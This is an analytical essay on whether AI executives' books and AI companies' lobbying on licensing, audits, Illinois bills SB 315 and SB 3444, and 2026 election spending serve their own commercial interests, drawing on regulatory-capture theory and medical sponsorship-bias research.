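Medicine provides the nearest evidence from outside the laboratory on whether money distorts what experts publish. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review by Lundh and colleagues, compared manufacturer-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with studies that had other sponsors. It covers 75 papers that together compared more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

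Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as the others to find that the sponsor's product worked (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37). At that ratio, if 60 out of 100 other studies had favourable results, about 76 out of 100 sponsored studies would too. Sponsored studies were also 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion (1.19 to 1.51), though Lundh and colleagues rated the evidence for this as low quality.

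The standard checks for flawed methods did not explain the difference. Sponsored studies did better on blinding, which means concealing who receives which treatment. But their conclusions agreed with their own results less often than those of other studies did (risk ratio 0.83, interval 0.70 to 0.98). Medical Xpress' *Industry funding biases drug trial studies in favor of sponsors' products* (2017) lists other ways a sponsor can influence a study, including how it frames questions and which results it reports. An author can do both in a book that contains no false statements.

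More recently, *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* reported that 92% of 303 trials funded by industry alone favoured the sponsor, compared with 80% of 106 trials funded jointly by industry and others. This does not prove that the money changed the results, because companies may prefer to pay for trials they expect to succeed.

The medical findings make it reasonable to suspect bias in an executive's book, but they don't indicate how much to expect. A drug company clearly gains when a trial shows that its drug works, whereas critics and defenders disagree about whether an AI executive gains from a warning. A warning is also more like a report of a drug's side effects than a claim that the drug works, and the review is almost uninformative about side effects. It found only four relevant papers, and the interval runs from 0.64 to 2.93, so sponsored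 studies could be less or more likely to report favourable results on harms.

Trials also follow written protocols and go through peer review, which trade books normally do not, so bias could be greater in a book. However, a risk ratio describes the average difference between groups of studies and cannot show that a particular study is biased, much less a particular book.

### How to test readers of the AI books

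None of these experiments used a book or a warning about AI. Even if a survey found that people trust AI executives less than academics or governments, it would not show that readers ignore executives' warnings, because the speaker in Koeske and Crano's experiment lost credibility without becoming less persuasive.

A direct test would give every reader the same passage from *The Coming Wave*, perhaps the one about small groups and local laboratories, and vary only what they learn about its author. One group would see no author's name, and a second would be told that a biologist with no investments wrote it. A third would be told that Suleyman, an AI insider, wrote it. A fourth would get the same description as the third plus a sentence saying that he gains financially if people believe the warning, and a fifth would instead be told that he loses financially.

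Readers would estimate the danger before reading, after reading, and again a month later. They would also rate the author's sincerity and knowledge. With about 400 people in each group, researchers would have an 80% chance of detecting a small effect of a fifth of a standard deviation.

Such a test could show whether an author's interests change what readers believe, but not whether readers discount his warning by the right amount, because the size of the danger from AI is unknown, unlike the value of the coin jars. Researchers could avoid this problem by using executives' AI forecasts whose dates have passed, as long as the readers didn't already know the outcomes.

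## What the books recommend and who would gain

The executives' books contain proposals as well as warnings, and the proposals are easier to check for self-interest because a reader can work out who would gain or lose from them. Suleyman was running Inflection AI when *The Coming Wave* appeared, so a proposal in it would have served his interests if it helped that company or harmed its rivals more.

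### The ten steps

Suleyman and Bhaskar present their ten steps as widening circles, from computer code to the whole of society, and say that no single step is enough.

1. Safety: a research effort like the Apollo moon programme, a reliable off switch, and a rule that companies spend a minimum share of their research budgets on safety, perhaps 20%.
2. Audits: outside checks on AI systems, and screening of all DNA synthesis.
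3. Choke points: using scarce supplies, such as advanced chips, to slow development.
4. Makers: critics of technology should help to build it.
5. Businesses: companies should combine profit with a social purpose.
6. Governments: states should build technology themselves, license the most advanced systems and tax capital more.
7. Alliances: treaties, and an international AI Audit Authority.
8. Culture: developers should admit failures openly and pause before they publish.
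9. Movements: the public should apply pressure, partly through citizens' assemblies.
10. Coherence: the other nine steps should work together.

Treaties, public movements and coherence are too general to favour any particular company. The safety budget would have cost Inflection money in proportion to its size, so it would not have favoured large firms over small ones. Admitting failures openly could be expensive for a young company, since one bad disclosure might drive away its users. The fifth step would have cost Inflection very little because it was already a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated social purpose as well as a profit motive.

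### Licences for the most advanced systems

Suleyman wants only "responsible certified developers" to produce the most sophisticated AI systems. To keep its licence, a company would have to follow safety standards, assess risks, keep records and monitor its systems after release. He models this on aviation, which he says has "an extremely strict licensing regime", according to Axios' *AI pioneer Mustafa Suleyman* (2023).

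Much of the cost of a licence like this is the same for a large firm as for a small one. Suppose it came to $10 million a year. Inflection would have spent less than 1% of the $1.3 billion it had just raised, while a start-up with $10 million in the bank would have had nothing left. The start-up could avoid the licence by building less advanced systems, so the rule would mainly hurt small firms trying to catch up with the leaders. Google and OpenAI would have gained more from the rule than Inflection, which was itself a newcomer and might have had to wait for approval.

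Developers who publish their models would lose the most. A company cannot monitor a system once strangers have downloaded it, and Meta had released its Llama 2 model for download that July. In a passage that P2P Foundation's *Technological Containment* reprints, Suleyman writes that "complete openness will push humanity off the narrow path" and that containment will require some censorship. He concedes that people may see this, perhaps rightly, as American hegemony and Western selfishness. Inflection kept its model private, so restrictions on openness would have hurt its competitors more.

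Suleyman made two remarks to Axios that strengthen the suspicion of self-interest. He suggested that the United States could apply the thinking behind its export controls on China at home, to limit who develops the most powerful AI. He also said that the new AI leaders were more responsible than the heads of older technology companies. If only responsible developers may compete, the definition of "responsible" decides who benefits, and Suleyman had already described his own group of founders that way.

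People who do not run AI companies also want licences. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, recommends licensing and audits for the most advanced general-purpose systems, and would make developers prove that a system is fit for release. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms and society, has published the opposite view, that licensing would help technology companies keep their products secret and give them no incentive to worry about safety. The institute's support shows that someone can favour licences without sharing Suleyman's financial interest, but it doesn't show why he favours them.

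### Audits and limits on self-improvement

Audits would have been against Suleyman's interest because Inflection would have had to let outsiders examine its most valuable asset, and a bad result could have frightened investors. But audits would also burden smaller firms more.

He also wants companies to check the identity of customers who use their models through an API, a connection that lets one firm's software use another's. Banks already make similar checks. Inflection's main product was a chatbot for the public, so this rule would have burdened OpenAI more, since it sold API access to other businesses.

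In an interview with Fortune (2023), Suleyman proposed another limit, on "recursive self improvement", meaning an AI system's ability to improve itself. He thought developers should not let a system update its own code without human oversight. Accepting this limit would be a real sacrifice for any company trying to build the best model, because it would give up a possible way to overtake its rivals. The LessWrong *Book review* complains that the book spends only one sentence on avoiding self-improvement and autonomy. But Suleyman discussed the idea openly with Fortune in the month the book came out.

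### Chips as a choke point

A few companies control the supplies that advanced AI needs. Nvidia designs most of the chips, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them, ASML in the Netherlands makes the machines TSMC uses, and six companies dominate large-scale cloud computing. Suleyman argues that governments could use this concentration to slow AI down and give regulators more time.

A general slowdown would have hurt his backers. Nvidia would have sold fewer chips, and Microsoft would have had less computing power to rent out. The effect on Inflection is harder to judge. It needed chips to compete with Google and OpenAI, but it was already assembling a large cluster, and a later shortage would have protected it from newcomers without chips.

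Suleyman made a narrower proposal to journalists as the book came out. Gordon (2023), in *U.S. should use Nvidia’s powerful chips as a ‘chokepoint’ to force adoption*, reported his view that Washington should use Nvidia's chips to make companies adopt AI rules. According to TechCentral, he wanted the government to require every buyer of the chips to accept at least the voluntary AI safety commitments that leading companies had recently made, and probably more.

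Inflection had made those commitments at the White House in July, along with six other companies. The minimum version of the rule would therefore have required nothing new of Inflection, while binding competitors that had not signed. It would hardly have hurt Nvidia either, since customers could sign and keep buying. Thomas (2023), writing for a cryptocurrency news site, reported that rights groups thought rules of this kind served the industry instead of society. That criticism is fair for the minimum version but weaker for anything stricter, because Inflection would have had to obey the stricter rule too.

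### Critics as builders

Suleyman argues that credible critics of technology must be practitioners, because people who build a technology can change its course and those who write articles about it usually cannot. Mitcham and Fuchs, in Issues in Science and Technology, note that he presents himself as a model by recalling his emphasis on ethics and safety when he founded DeepMind.

This step serves his interest more plainly than the other nine. It justifies his career and encourages people who worry about AI to work for companies like his. It also lowers the standing of critics with no financial stake in AI, such as academics and campaigners, who were then the people most likely to criticise Inflection. The LessWrong reviewer objects that the advice depends on controversial assumptions that Suleyman doesn't adequately explain. One is that a worried employee will influence the company more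 than it influences her, or more than her work speeds up the technology she fears.

But in the same step, Suleyman says that people who build a technology have the main responsibility for proving that it is safe and for solving the problems it causes. If governments had enforced this, Inflection would have had to pay for that work.

### A larger state and higher taxes on capital

Suleyman wants governments to build their own technology and stop depending on outsourced expertise. Contractors would lose business, and AI companies would have to compete with the state for engineers. Inflection, which offered its chatbot to the public, had fewer government sales to lose than Microsoft or Google.

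His tax proposals would cost the industry much more. He points out that the United States taxes labour at an average rate of 25% but equipment and software at only 5%. He wants to shift the burden from workers to capital, tax automation, and perhaps make companies pay the public a fixed portion of their value as a dividend. If the portion were 2% a year, a company worth $5 billion would owe $100 million even in a year without profits. This would be especially hard on AI start-ups, which investors often value highly before they earn much. Suleyman mainly has giant corporations in mind, so Inflection might not have had to pay the dividend, but Microsoft and Nvidia would.

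Brookings, a think tank in Washington, warns that taxes on robots and computing would discourage investment in AI infrastructure. It means this as an objection to such taxes, but the warning is also evidence that they would hurt AI companies. An executive who wanted only to protect his company would have had no reason to propose a similar tax.

### The proposals of Schmidt and his co-authors

Schmidt's interests were broader than Suleyman's, covering Google stock, AI start-ups and defence firms. The licensing Rotenberg found in the book would require testing an AI system's proficiency. Google could afford the tests more easily than a start-up could, though the tests might also delay Google's products.

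Kissinger, Schmidt and Huttenlocher want international accords on military AI. Such accords would reduce defence firms' sales if they limited weapons, rather than only committing governments to talks. Whittaker and Suchman focus instead on how the three treat large companies' computing power as critical national infrastructure. This treatment would closely fit Schmidt's interest, because governments pay for and protect infrastructure they consider critical.

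*Genesis* is harder on technology companies. Coleman's *Artificial Intelligence, Hope, and the Human Spirit* reports that Kissinger, Schmidt and Mundie warn of a few corporations, including OpenAI, Google and Baidu, with so much talent and computing power that they may leave democratic governments "enfeebled". Coleman reads the book as a call for institutions strong enough to resist corporate monopolies, and for international standards on transparency and accountability. Google would lose from such institutions, and so could Microsoft, which Mundie was advising.

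The authors differ on how much agreement between countries is possible. Coleman reports that Kissinger hoped for something like the nuclear non-proliferation treaties, while Schmidt and Mundie cautioned that AI was changing too fast for such agreements to be easy. Their caution may be correct, but it also suits people who invest in AI companies.

*Genesis* also discusses alignment, which means making an AI system pursue the aims its makers or users intend. The authors define dignity and ask whether people will become more like machines or machines more like people. A review on the blog Bayesian Investor calls the book's treatment of AI's future "frustratingly abstract and vague". Companies would gain or lose from the definition of dignity only if someone turned it into a requirement.

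### Comparing the proposals

The table judges each proposal by its effect on the author's own interests at publication, which for Suleyman means mainly Inflection.

| Book | Proposal | Likely winners | Likely losers | Author's interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Coming Wave* | Licences for the most advanced systems | Google, OpenAI, well-funded start-ups | Poorer start-ups, open developers | Fits |
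| *The Coming Wave* | Limits on openness | Developers of private models | Meta, open developers | Fits |
| *The Coming Wave* | Chips only for firms that accept the voluntary commitments | Firms that had signed | Firms that had not | Fits |
| *The Coming Wave* | Critics become builders | AI companies | Outside critics | Fits |
| *The Coming Wave* | Companies with a social purpose | Firms already organised this way | Ordinary companies | Fits |
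| *The Coming Wave* | Slower supply of chips | Firms that already have chips | Nvidia, newcomers | Unclear |
| *The Coming Wave* | Minimum spending on safety | Safety researchers | All developers | Cuts against |
| *The Coming Wave* | Outside audits | Auditors, users | All developers | Cuts against |
| *The Coming Wave* | Limits on self-improving AI | Regulators, slower rivals | Leading developers | Cuts against |
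| *The Coming Wave* | Open admission of failures | Users, other developers | Firms with failures to report | Cuts against |
| *The Coming Wave* | Higher taxes on capital | Workers, governments | Large technology companies, investors | Cuts against |
| *The Coming Wave* | Governments build technology | Public agencies, engineers | Contractors | Neutral |
| *The Coming Wave* | Treaties and citizens' assemblies | The public | No particular firm | Neutral |
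| *The Age of AI* | Tests of proficiency | Large developers | Small developers | Fits |
| *The Age of AI* | Accords on military AI | States that fear a surprise attack | Some defence firms | Unclear |
| *Genesis* | Institutions that resist corporate monopolies | Governments, smaller firms | Google, Microsoft | Cuts against |
| *Genesis* | A definition of dignity for alignment | Nobody in particular | Nobody in particular | Neutral |

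In *The Coming Wave*, as many proposals go against Suleyman's interest as serve it. A purely selfish author would probably have left out the audits and the taxes. But the count may overstate how selfless he was, because some proposals are more likely to become law than others. A tax that would cost a company $100 million but has a 1% chance of passing has an expected cost of only $1 million. Asking chip buyers to accept commitments that leading companies had already made was a much smaller change than rebuilding the tax system.

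Captain Brad Worley of the US Air Force, reviewing the book for Air University, calls most or all of the ten steps "grandiose and largely unattainable" and notes that Suleyman himself admits containment is nearly impossible. If Worley is right, Suleyman risked little by publishing even the expensive proposals. They still have some value as evidence, because critics can quote them whenever his company opposes a rule like the ones he proposed.

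### What the books tell readers about their authors

In the first chapter of the 2025 paperback of his book with Bhaskar, Suleyman describes himself as "a founder of two AI companies" and writes, "I am biased when it comes to the question of whether this matters." He admits to a knowledge bias there but does not say that some of his proposals might help his company. The chapter describes how he founded DeepMind but never names Inflection or its investors.

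He does name Inflection in a later chapter, where he says that it can match the performance of OpenAI's GPT-3 with a system one twenty-fifth the size. Readers learn from this that he has a company and that its technology is impressive.

The biographies are accurate but incomplete. In its description of the 2023 audiobook, Suleyman and Bhaskar's publisher first introduced Suleyman as a co-founder of DeepMind, which he had left, although his position at Inflection was the more relevant conflict of interest. The paperback lists his jobs at Inflection, Google and Microsoft. It describes Bhaskar as a writer and publisher but doesn't mention that he was a consultant writer in residence from 2017 to 2019 at DeepMind, a company the book praises. Their page at the Next Big Idea Club does disclose that role.

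The publisher of *Genesis* was more forthcoming and disclosed Mundie's ties to Microsoft and to young AI companies. Disclosure matters more in *Genesis* than in most books because its authors criticise corporate power while two of them have financial ties to the corporations. Coleman's review calls Schmidt "a tech entrepreneur" and does not mention his holdings.

### The endorsers and Reid Hoffman's advice

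The website of The Coming Wave prints praise from 31 named endorsers. Three of them had a stake in Inflection. Bill Gates and Eric Schmidt had invested in it, and Reid Hoffman had co-founded it. The website identifies Hoffman as a co-founder of LinkedIn and Inflection but omits Gates's and Schmidt's investments. The 2025 paperback identifies Hoffman only as "co-founder of LinkedIn".

Other endorsers had institutional ties to Suleyman. His biography on the book's website lists a seat on *The Economist*'s board and a fellowship at Harvard's Belfer Center, and the magazine and the centre's director, Meghan O'Sullivan, praised the book. These ties do not show that the praise was insincere. The list also includes Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who had written a book about controlling AI, and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman. Without Gates, Schmidt and Hoffman, the list still has 28 endorsements,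 though someone selling the book chose all of them.

P2P Foundation's *Coming Wave* reprints Hoffman's review of the book. In the review, Hoffman recalls telling Suleyman, while the book was in progress, that concentrating on AI's risks "might do more harm than good". He thought many people knew less than Suleyman about AI's benefits and might panic by mistake. He also asked whether Suleyman had to add to the existing speculation about robot takeovers, which was already plentiful. Suleyman felt obliged to describe the risks as he saw them, and Hoffman says he is now grateful that he did.

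If Inflection's founders had agreed that frightening people was good for business, Hoffman would more likely have encouraged the book than argued against its emphasis. His account is therefore weak evidence against the idea that the company planned the warnings as advertising. Hoffman had an interest in making his co-founder look principled, and his review goes on to praise the AI tools that Inflection was creating for millions of people. He also describes a worry about public panic but doesn't mention lost sales, so his story doesn't establish that either man expected the book to hurt the company.

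### How reviewers judged the author's motives

Critics of *The Coming Wave* sometimes cite the word "self-serving" from the Publishers Weekly review. The reviewer applied it only to Suleyman's account of DeepMind's achievements, which "can come across" that way. The reviewer also called the book "shrewd" and "sober", and did not accuse Suleyman of proposing rules for his own benefit.

Other reviewers doubted his judgement more than his honesty. Mitcham and Fuchs call the book "much endorsed and promoted" but credit him with a sincere effort. They object that the Apollo programme had a daunting but clear engineering goal, whereas an international programme for AI safety would be more like an attempt to end poverty. They also ask whether he himself shows "pessimism aversion", his term for the habit of avoiding dark possibilities. Worley finds the book "overly alarmist" but well-intentioned.

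Some readers thought his position made the warning more credible. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li said it was important to see someone within the industry "write with such honesty and rigor", and the *Observer* called the book "heartfelt and candid". The publisher selected both comments for publicity. The LessWrong reviewer, whose review was not part of that publicity, also considered the book a serious attempt by a reputable authority.

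Bayesian Investor's reviewer of *Genesis* thought Kissinger's reputation would make some political and military leaders take the risks of AI more seriously. He recommended the book to anyone who trusts Kissinger's predictions far more than those of technology insiders. Those readers would have to overlook that both of Kissinger's co-authors were connected with tech companies.

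## Whether large firms want rules that shut out rivals

AI companies are accused of talking about danger in order to get regulation that only large firms can afford. How they respond to bills, and how some of them spend money on elections, helps to test this accusation. Suleyman could recommend licences and audits in *The Coming Wave* without his company having to do anything. Companies reveal more about the rules they want when a legislature is considering a bill, because they have to support it, oppose it or ask for changes.

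### Why an industry might ask for regulation

In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), George Stigler argued that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and mostly benefits it. He was disputing the common view that governments regulate industries mainly to protect the public. Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that he never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in the paper, though readers now associate him with it.

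Stigler gave oil as one example. Import quotas cost American consumers $5 billion a year or more, and he estimated that the industry would have found $2.5 billion in cash just as attractive. But the existing refiners would have had to share a cash subsidy with every new firm, whereas quotas let them keep the benefit. He predicted that any industry with enough political power would try to control who could enter it. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines, had not allowed any new trunk airline since 1938.

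An industry can also use regulation against a different industry. By the early 1930s, American railroads were losing short-distance freight to trucks. Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds of cargo if it served only one railroad station, but only 7,000 pounds if it served two or more and so competed with the trains. Established industries could use regulation against AI companies in the same way. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists schools, healthcare, lawyers and media companies among the established groups that AI threatens and that might try to influence an AI regulator.

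Stigler overstated his case, according to a critique in ProMarket that otherwise admires his paper. The economist Sam Peltzman defends a milder version, in which a rule can make the public safer and still reduce competition. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) gives his examples. Drug companies must prove that new medicines are safe and effective, which large firms can afford far more easily than small ones. The American banking reforms of 2010 made banks safer but drove many smaller banks out of business. Similarly, a licence for advanced AI could protect the public and also help Google by reducing competition.

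*Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), by the economist Bruce Yandle, explains how such rules win public support. Yandle joined a government council in 1976 to review proposed regulations. He expected companies to welcome his efforts to remove costly ones, but some feared he would succeed. He compares these companies to the bootleggers who sold illegal alcohol in the American South. Baptists campaigned for laws that closed bars and liquor stores on Sundays because they disapproved of drinking, and bootleggers supported the same laws because the closures sent them customers.

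Under Yandle's theory, AI safety campaigners would be the Baptists and a large AI company would be the bootlegger. The campaigners' sincerity would not rule out self-interest on the company's part. But unlike a bootlegger, an executive may both believe in the danger and expect to profit from the rule.

### The accusation in 2023

In 2023, the computer scientist Andrew Ng told the *Australian Financial Review* that some large technology companies "would rather not have to try to compete with open source", meaning AI models that anyone can download. He said they were therefore "creating fear of AI leading to human extinction", which lobbyists used to argue for damaging laws. Ng co-founded the research team Google Brain and taught OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, at Stanford. Business Insider, which reported Ng's remarks, noted that Altman, Demis Hassabis of DeepMind and Dario Amodei of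 Anthropic had signed a statement in May 2023 comparing the risks of AI with those of pandemics and nuclear war.

Ng feared that talk of extinction would lead to licensing, which he thought could crush innovation, though he didn't object to all regulation. In the remarks Business Insider reported, he named no company or bill, so his claim is hard to check.

Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, accused Hassabis and other chief executives of "massive corporate lobbying" to keep AI in the hands of a few companies, according to NBC Chicago's *Google DeepMind boss hits back at Meta AI chief over 'fearmongering' claim*. He also said some leaders were helping people who wanted to ban open-source AI, as Mint's *DeepMind chief defends AI warning* (2023) reported. His employer had a stake in the argument, since restrictions on open-source AI would have hurt Meta, the developer of Llama 2, more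 than Google's DeepMind.

Hassabis denied that his company was seeking regulatory capture. His denial is very weak evidence against LeCun's charge, since he would have denied it even if it were true.

*Is the AI Doomsday Narrative the Product of a Big Tech Conspiracy*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, offers a better reply. It argues that most leaders of large technology companies play down or dismiss the risk of extinction. Even Altman, whom it quotes, told an interviewer that people are already good at working with tools and institutions more capable than any one person. If the whole industry hoped to profit from fear, more of its leaders would presumably be spreading it. However, Ng and LeCun accused only some companies, and a few leading developers could pursue the strategy without the rest.

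*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* also weakens the accusation. It says that in recent decades the technology industry has been "remarkably unlikely to lobby for regulatory moats", although large firms have often used existing rules to their advantage. The concession is useful because the paper opposes a central AI regulator, and a history of such lobbying would have strengthened its case.

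### How a size threshold changes who pays

Suppose a rule costs every AI developer, large or small, $10 million a year. The table shows what happens if a legislature exempts companies with revenue of $500 million or less.

| Annual revenue | Share of revenue without an exemption | Share of revenue with the exemption |
|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| $1 billion | 1% | 1% |
| $50 million | 20% | 0% |

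When a rule exempts small companies, only larger ones bear the cost of complying, so the rule does not protect them from small competitors. A critic who says a rule shuts out rivals therefore has to check which companies are exempt.

The threshold itself creates a smaller problem. A company that grows from $499 million to $501 million earns $2 million more but has to spend $10 million more. It might delay its growth for a year or raise its prices to make crossing the threshold worthwhile.

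Stigler expected politics to help small firms, because they have more influence over legislators than their market share alone would give them. In 1959, the American government gave the smallest refineries oil import quotas equal to 11.4% of the oil they processed each day, and gave the largest 3.8%.

### Illinois SB 315

In July 2026, Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois signed Senate Bill 315, the first American law to require independent audits of large AI developers. It covers frontier models, defined as those trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), a law firm's guide for clients, the heavier duties apply only to developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

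| Duty | Frontier developers with $500 million or less | Frontier developers above $500 million |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a report before releasing a model | Yes | Yes, with the results of risk assessments |
| Report critical safety incidents within 72 hours | Yes | Yes |
| Publish and follow a safety framework | No | Yes, from 2028 |
| Pay for an independent audit every year | No | Yes, from 2028 |
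| Send the state regular summaries of risks from internal use | No | Yes |
| File ownership details and pay fees to cover the state's costs | No | Yes |

The law counts affiliates' revenue, so a large company cannot escape an audit by putting its models in a small subsidiary. A start-up below the revenue threshold still has duties if it trains a model above the computing threshold, but few can train one that large yet. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* says that only a handful of models pass the computing threshold now, and that analysts expect about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. More small developers may therefore have to publish reports in future.

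The penalties favour large companies because they are capped at fixed amounts, $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For a company with $10 billion in revenue, the higher maximum is 0.03% of revenue. A developer with $50 million in revenue that failed to report an incident could lose 2% for a first violation.

SB 315 is much milder than the licensing that Suleyman recommended. A developer must publish, report and submit to audits, but it doesn't need permission to release a model. The law also doesn't stop developers from giving models away, as Ng and LeCun feared regulation would. The required safety framework covers the security of a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, only if the developer hasn't released them.

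### Who supported the bill

The bill passed the Illinois House by 110 votes to 0 and the Senate by 52 to 5, with support from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Governing's *Illinois Moves to Become the First State to Mandate AI Safety Audits* (2026). SCETV's *Illinois Lawmakers Pass Legislation on AI Regulation, Insurance Rates* reported that the American Innovators Network, which represents AI start-ups, asked legislators to reconsider.

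The law's largest costs fall on companies like OpenAI and Anthropic, and most start-ups will never train a model big enough for it to cover. Support from two leading developers and opposition from a start-up group fit the moat theory, but start-ups that the law doesn't cover may still object because they hope to become large or expect stricter laws to follow. The list of supporters is therefore weaker evidence than the contents of the law.

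Some of the industry opposed the bill too, including NetChoice, a trade association that campaigns for free enterprise online. Its *Testimony in Opposition to Illinois SB 315* (2026) argued that nobody had yet established standards for auditing the safety of frontier models, or a way to certify the auditors. It also complained that compliance would harm start-ups more than "large incumbents". This is the moat argument, but NetChoice used it against audits that only companies above $500 million would have to pay for. A trade association can use start-ups as cover, as Yandle's bootleggers used Baptists. NetChoice's complaint about missing standards was much stronger than its argument about start-ups, though its remark that investors consider future costs was reasonable.

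The law could still give Anthropic an advantage over other large developers. Anthropic said that the bill makes practices "leading labs already follow voluntarily" a baseline for every leading developer. If Anthropic already publishes a safety framework and protects whistleblowers, those requirements will require little new work from it, while a large competitor that does neither will have to start. Suleyman's plan to sell chips only to firms that accepted the voluntary commitments would have worked similarly. But a competitor covered by the law would have revenue of more than $500 million and could afford to catch up.

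Companies also influenced the bill's details. The Daily Herald reports that legislators amended it to answer concerns from Anthropic, Senate Republicans, the group Secure AI and the state's emergency management agency. The amendments clarified who could carry out an audit and what it should include, and protected companies' confidential information. Legislators also delayed the effective date from 2027 to 2028.

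*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) warns that legislators who know they lack expertise turn for it to the dominant technology companies, which have their own interests in the outcome. The amendments could be an example, but some were sensible regardless of who asked for them, because auditors need relevant expertise and AI companies have secrets that could be stolen.

### OpenAI and the liability shield

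OpenAI had earlier supported a very different Illinois bill, SB 3444, introduced in February 2026. Under that bill, a developer would not be liable for certain catastrophes that its model caused, including the death or serious injury of 100 or more people, provided it had not caused them intentionally or recklessly. In return, it would have to publish a safety protocol and a transparency report, according to the official summary of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026).

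Munis (2026), in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground*, asked two law professors about the bill. Anat Lior of Drexel University said that liability for very dangerous activities does not normally depend on the company's state of mind, and that intent would be very hard to prove. Gabriel Weil of Touro University called the approach "pretty indefensible" because developers would gain almost complete protection in exchange for meeting a weak requirement. Weil had already worked with legislators elsewhere on bills to increase AI developers' liability.

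Anthropic opposed SB 3444 as a "get-out-of-jail-free card". It supported another bill, SB 3261, which would have made developers liable if their models seriously harmed children. OpenAI replied that SB 3444 would reduce the risk of serious harm while letting people and businesses use the technology.

OpenAI executive Chris Lehane later said that the company's blanket support for SB 3444 had been an oversight and that it had never supported the liability shield, according to WIRED's *Illinois Lawmakers Just Passed America's Strongest AI Safety Bill*. This is hard to reconcile with the company's earlier conduct, because the shield was the bill's central provision and an OpenAI employee had testified in favour of the bill. But OpenAI went on to endorse SB 315, which contains no such shield.

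The liability shield in SB 3444 is evidence against the moat theory, at least for OpenAI. A company trying to keep out small competitors would want a rule that was expensive to follow, but the bill would have cost developers little and protected the largest from lawsuits they might otherwise lose.

### State laws and federal pre-emption

In its testimony for SB 3444, OpenAI also warned against a "patchwork of inconsistent state requirements" and asked for a unified federal approach, according to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm*. Many AI companies want pre-emption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject.

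The complaint about a patchwork of state laws is reasonable. If three states each imposed a different requirement that cost $10 million to meet, a company would pay $30 million, which would hurt a small company most. But Illinois, California and New York use nearly the same definitions, including the $500 million threshold. Latham & Watkins tell developers who already comply in California and New York that Illinois will require no significant new spending for more than a year. This may help explain why OpenAI could support SB 315 so soon after complaining about inconsistent rules. By then it was praising "reverse federalism", in which similar state laws lead to a national one.

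The effect of pre-emption on safety depends on the federal law that replaces the state ones. SB 315 already lets a developer follow federal rules instead, if the state's emergency management agency finds them substantially equivalent. In June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that set up a voluntary government review of new frontier models. If Congress overrode the state laws and left only that review, developers would no longer have to undergo audits.

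### Money in the 2026 elections

AI companies and their investors financed both sides of this argument. Leading the Future is a super PAC, a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections. It favours light federal regulation and raised more than $125 million in 2025, according to Fox News' *Trump-backed candidates score major boost from deep-pocketed AI Super PAC* (2026). Its donors include OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, whose firm is among the largest investors in AI companies. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reported that Andreessen and Horowitz gave $116 million to political causes during this election cycle, mainly to Republicans.

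The rival network, Public First, supports candidates who want stricter regulation. Anthropic provided half of the $80 million that Public First Action had raised during the campaign, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026). NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026) reported that Public First had spent more than $63 million and Leading the Future at least $54 million by the November elections.

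Their most expensive contest was the congressional race of Alex Bores, the architect of New York's AI law. Leading the Future spent $8 million to oppose him, and Public First spent $15 million to support him. He lost the Democratic primary in June.

Investors in start-ups have an obvious reason to oppose rules that shut out smaller rivals, but New York's law is a poor example of such rules. It has the same $500 million threshold as the Illinois law, so it exempts smaller developers from the heavier duties. Leading the Future's campaign against Bores therefore makes more sense as an attempt to discourage regulation in general than as a defence of small companies against large ones. Its donors may also have feared that he would write a stricter law in Congress.

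Brockman's donations show that a company's public position may not reflect everything its leaders want. OpenAI endorsed SB 315 in the same year that Brockman, its president, funded opponents of state AI laws. He gave the money personally. After Bores lost, OpenAI employees objected so strongly that Brockman abandoned a second donation of $25 million.

Anthropic's spending is good evidence that it wants regulation, but weaker evidence that it wants regulation for the public's sake. Spending $40 million on rules that would bind the company itself could count as a costly signal, but the rules would also bind its largest competitors, some of which may find them harder to follow.

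Public First's higher spending didn't necessarily give it more influence. A federal law must pass both chambers of Congress and avoid a presidential veto, so a group that wants to stop legislation needs fewer allies than one that wants to pass it. A larger share of Leading the Future's candidates also won, 41 of 48 compared with 10 of 17 for Public First, but many of them ran in safe seats. Leading the Future's spending didn't always go to candidates who agreed with it. It spent over $2 million on advertisements supporting Byron Donalds, who won the governorship of Florida and came out in favour of state AI regulation.

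### Whether a slowdown would protect the leaders

Suleyman also recommended slowing AI development. Critics could object that a slowdown agreed between companies or governments would favour whoever was ahead when it began. Stigler noticed that regulators often hold back the growth of new firms as well as their entry. In his time, for example, a new savings and loan company was not allowed to attract customers by paying more than the usual local interest rate.

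The design of a slowdown determines how much it would help the leading company. Suppose one AI company is 12 months of work ahead of another. If both have to work at half speed, the second company will need 24 months to reach the level the leader has already achieved, so the leader keeps its advantage for twice as long. But if governments forbid anyone to go beyond the leader's present level, the second company can catch up in 12 months.

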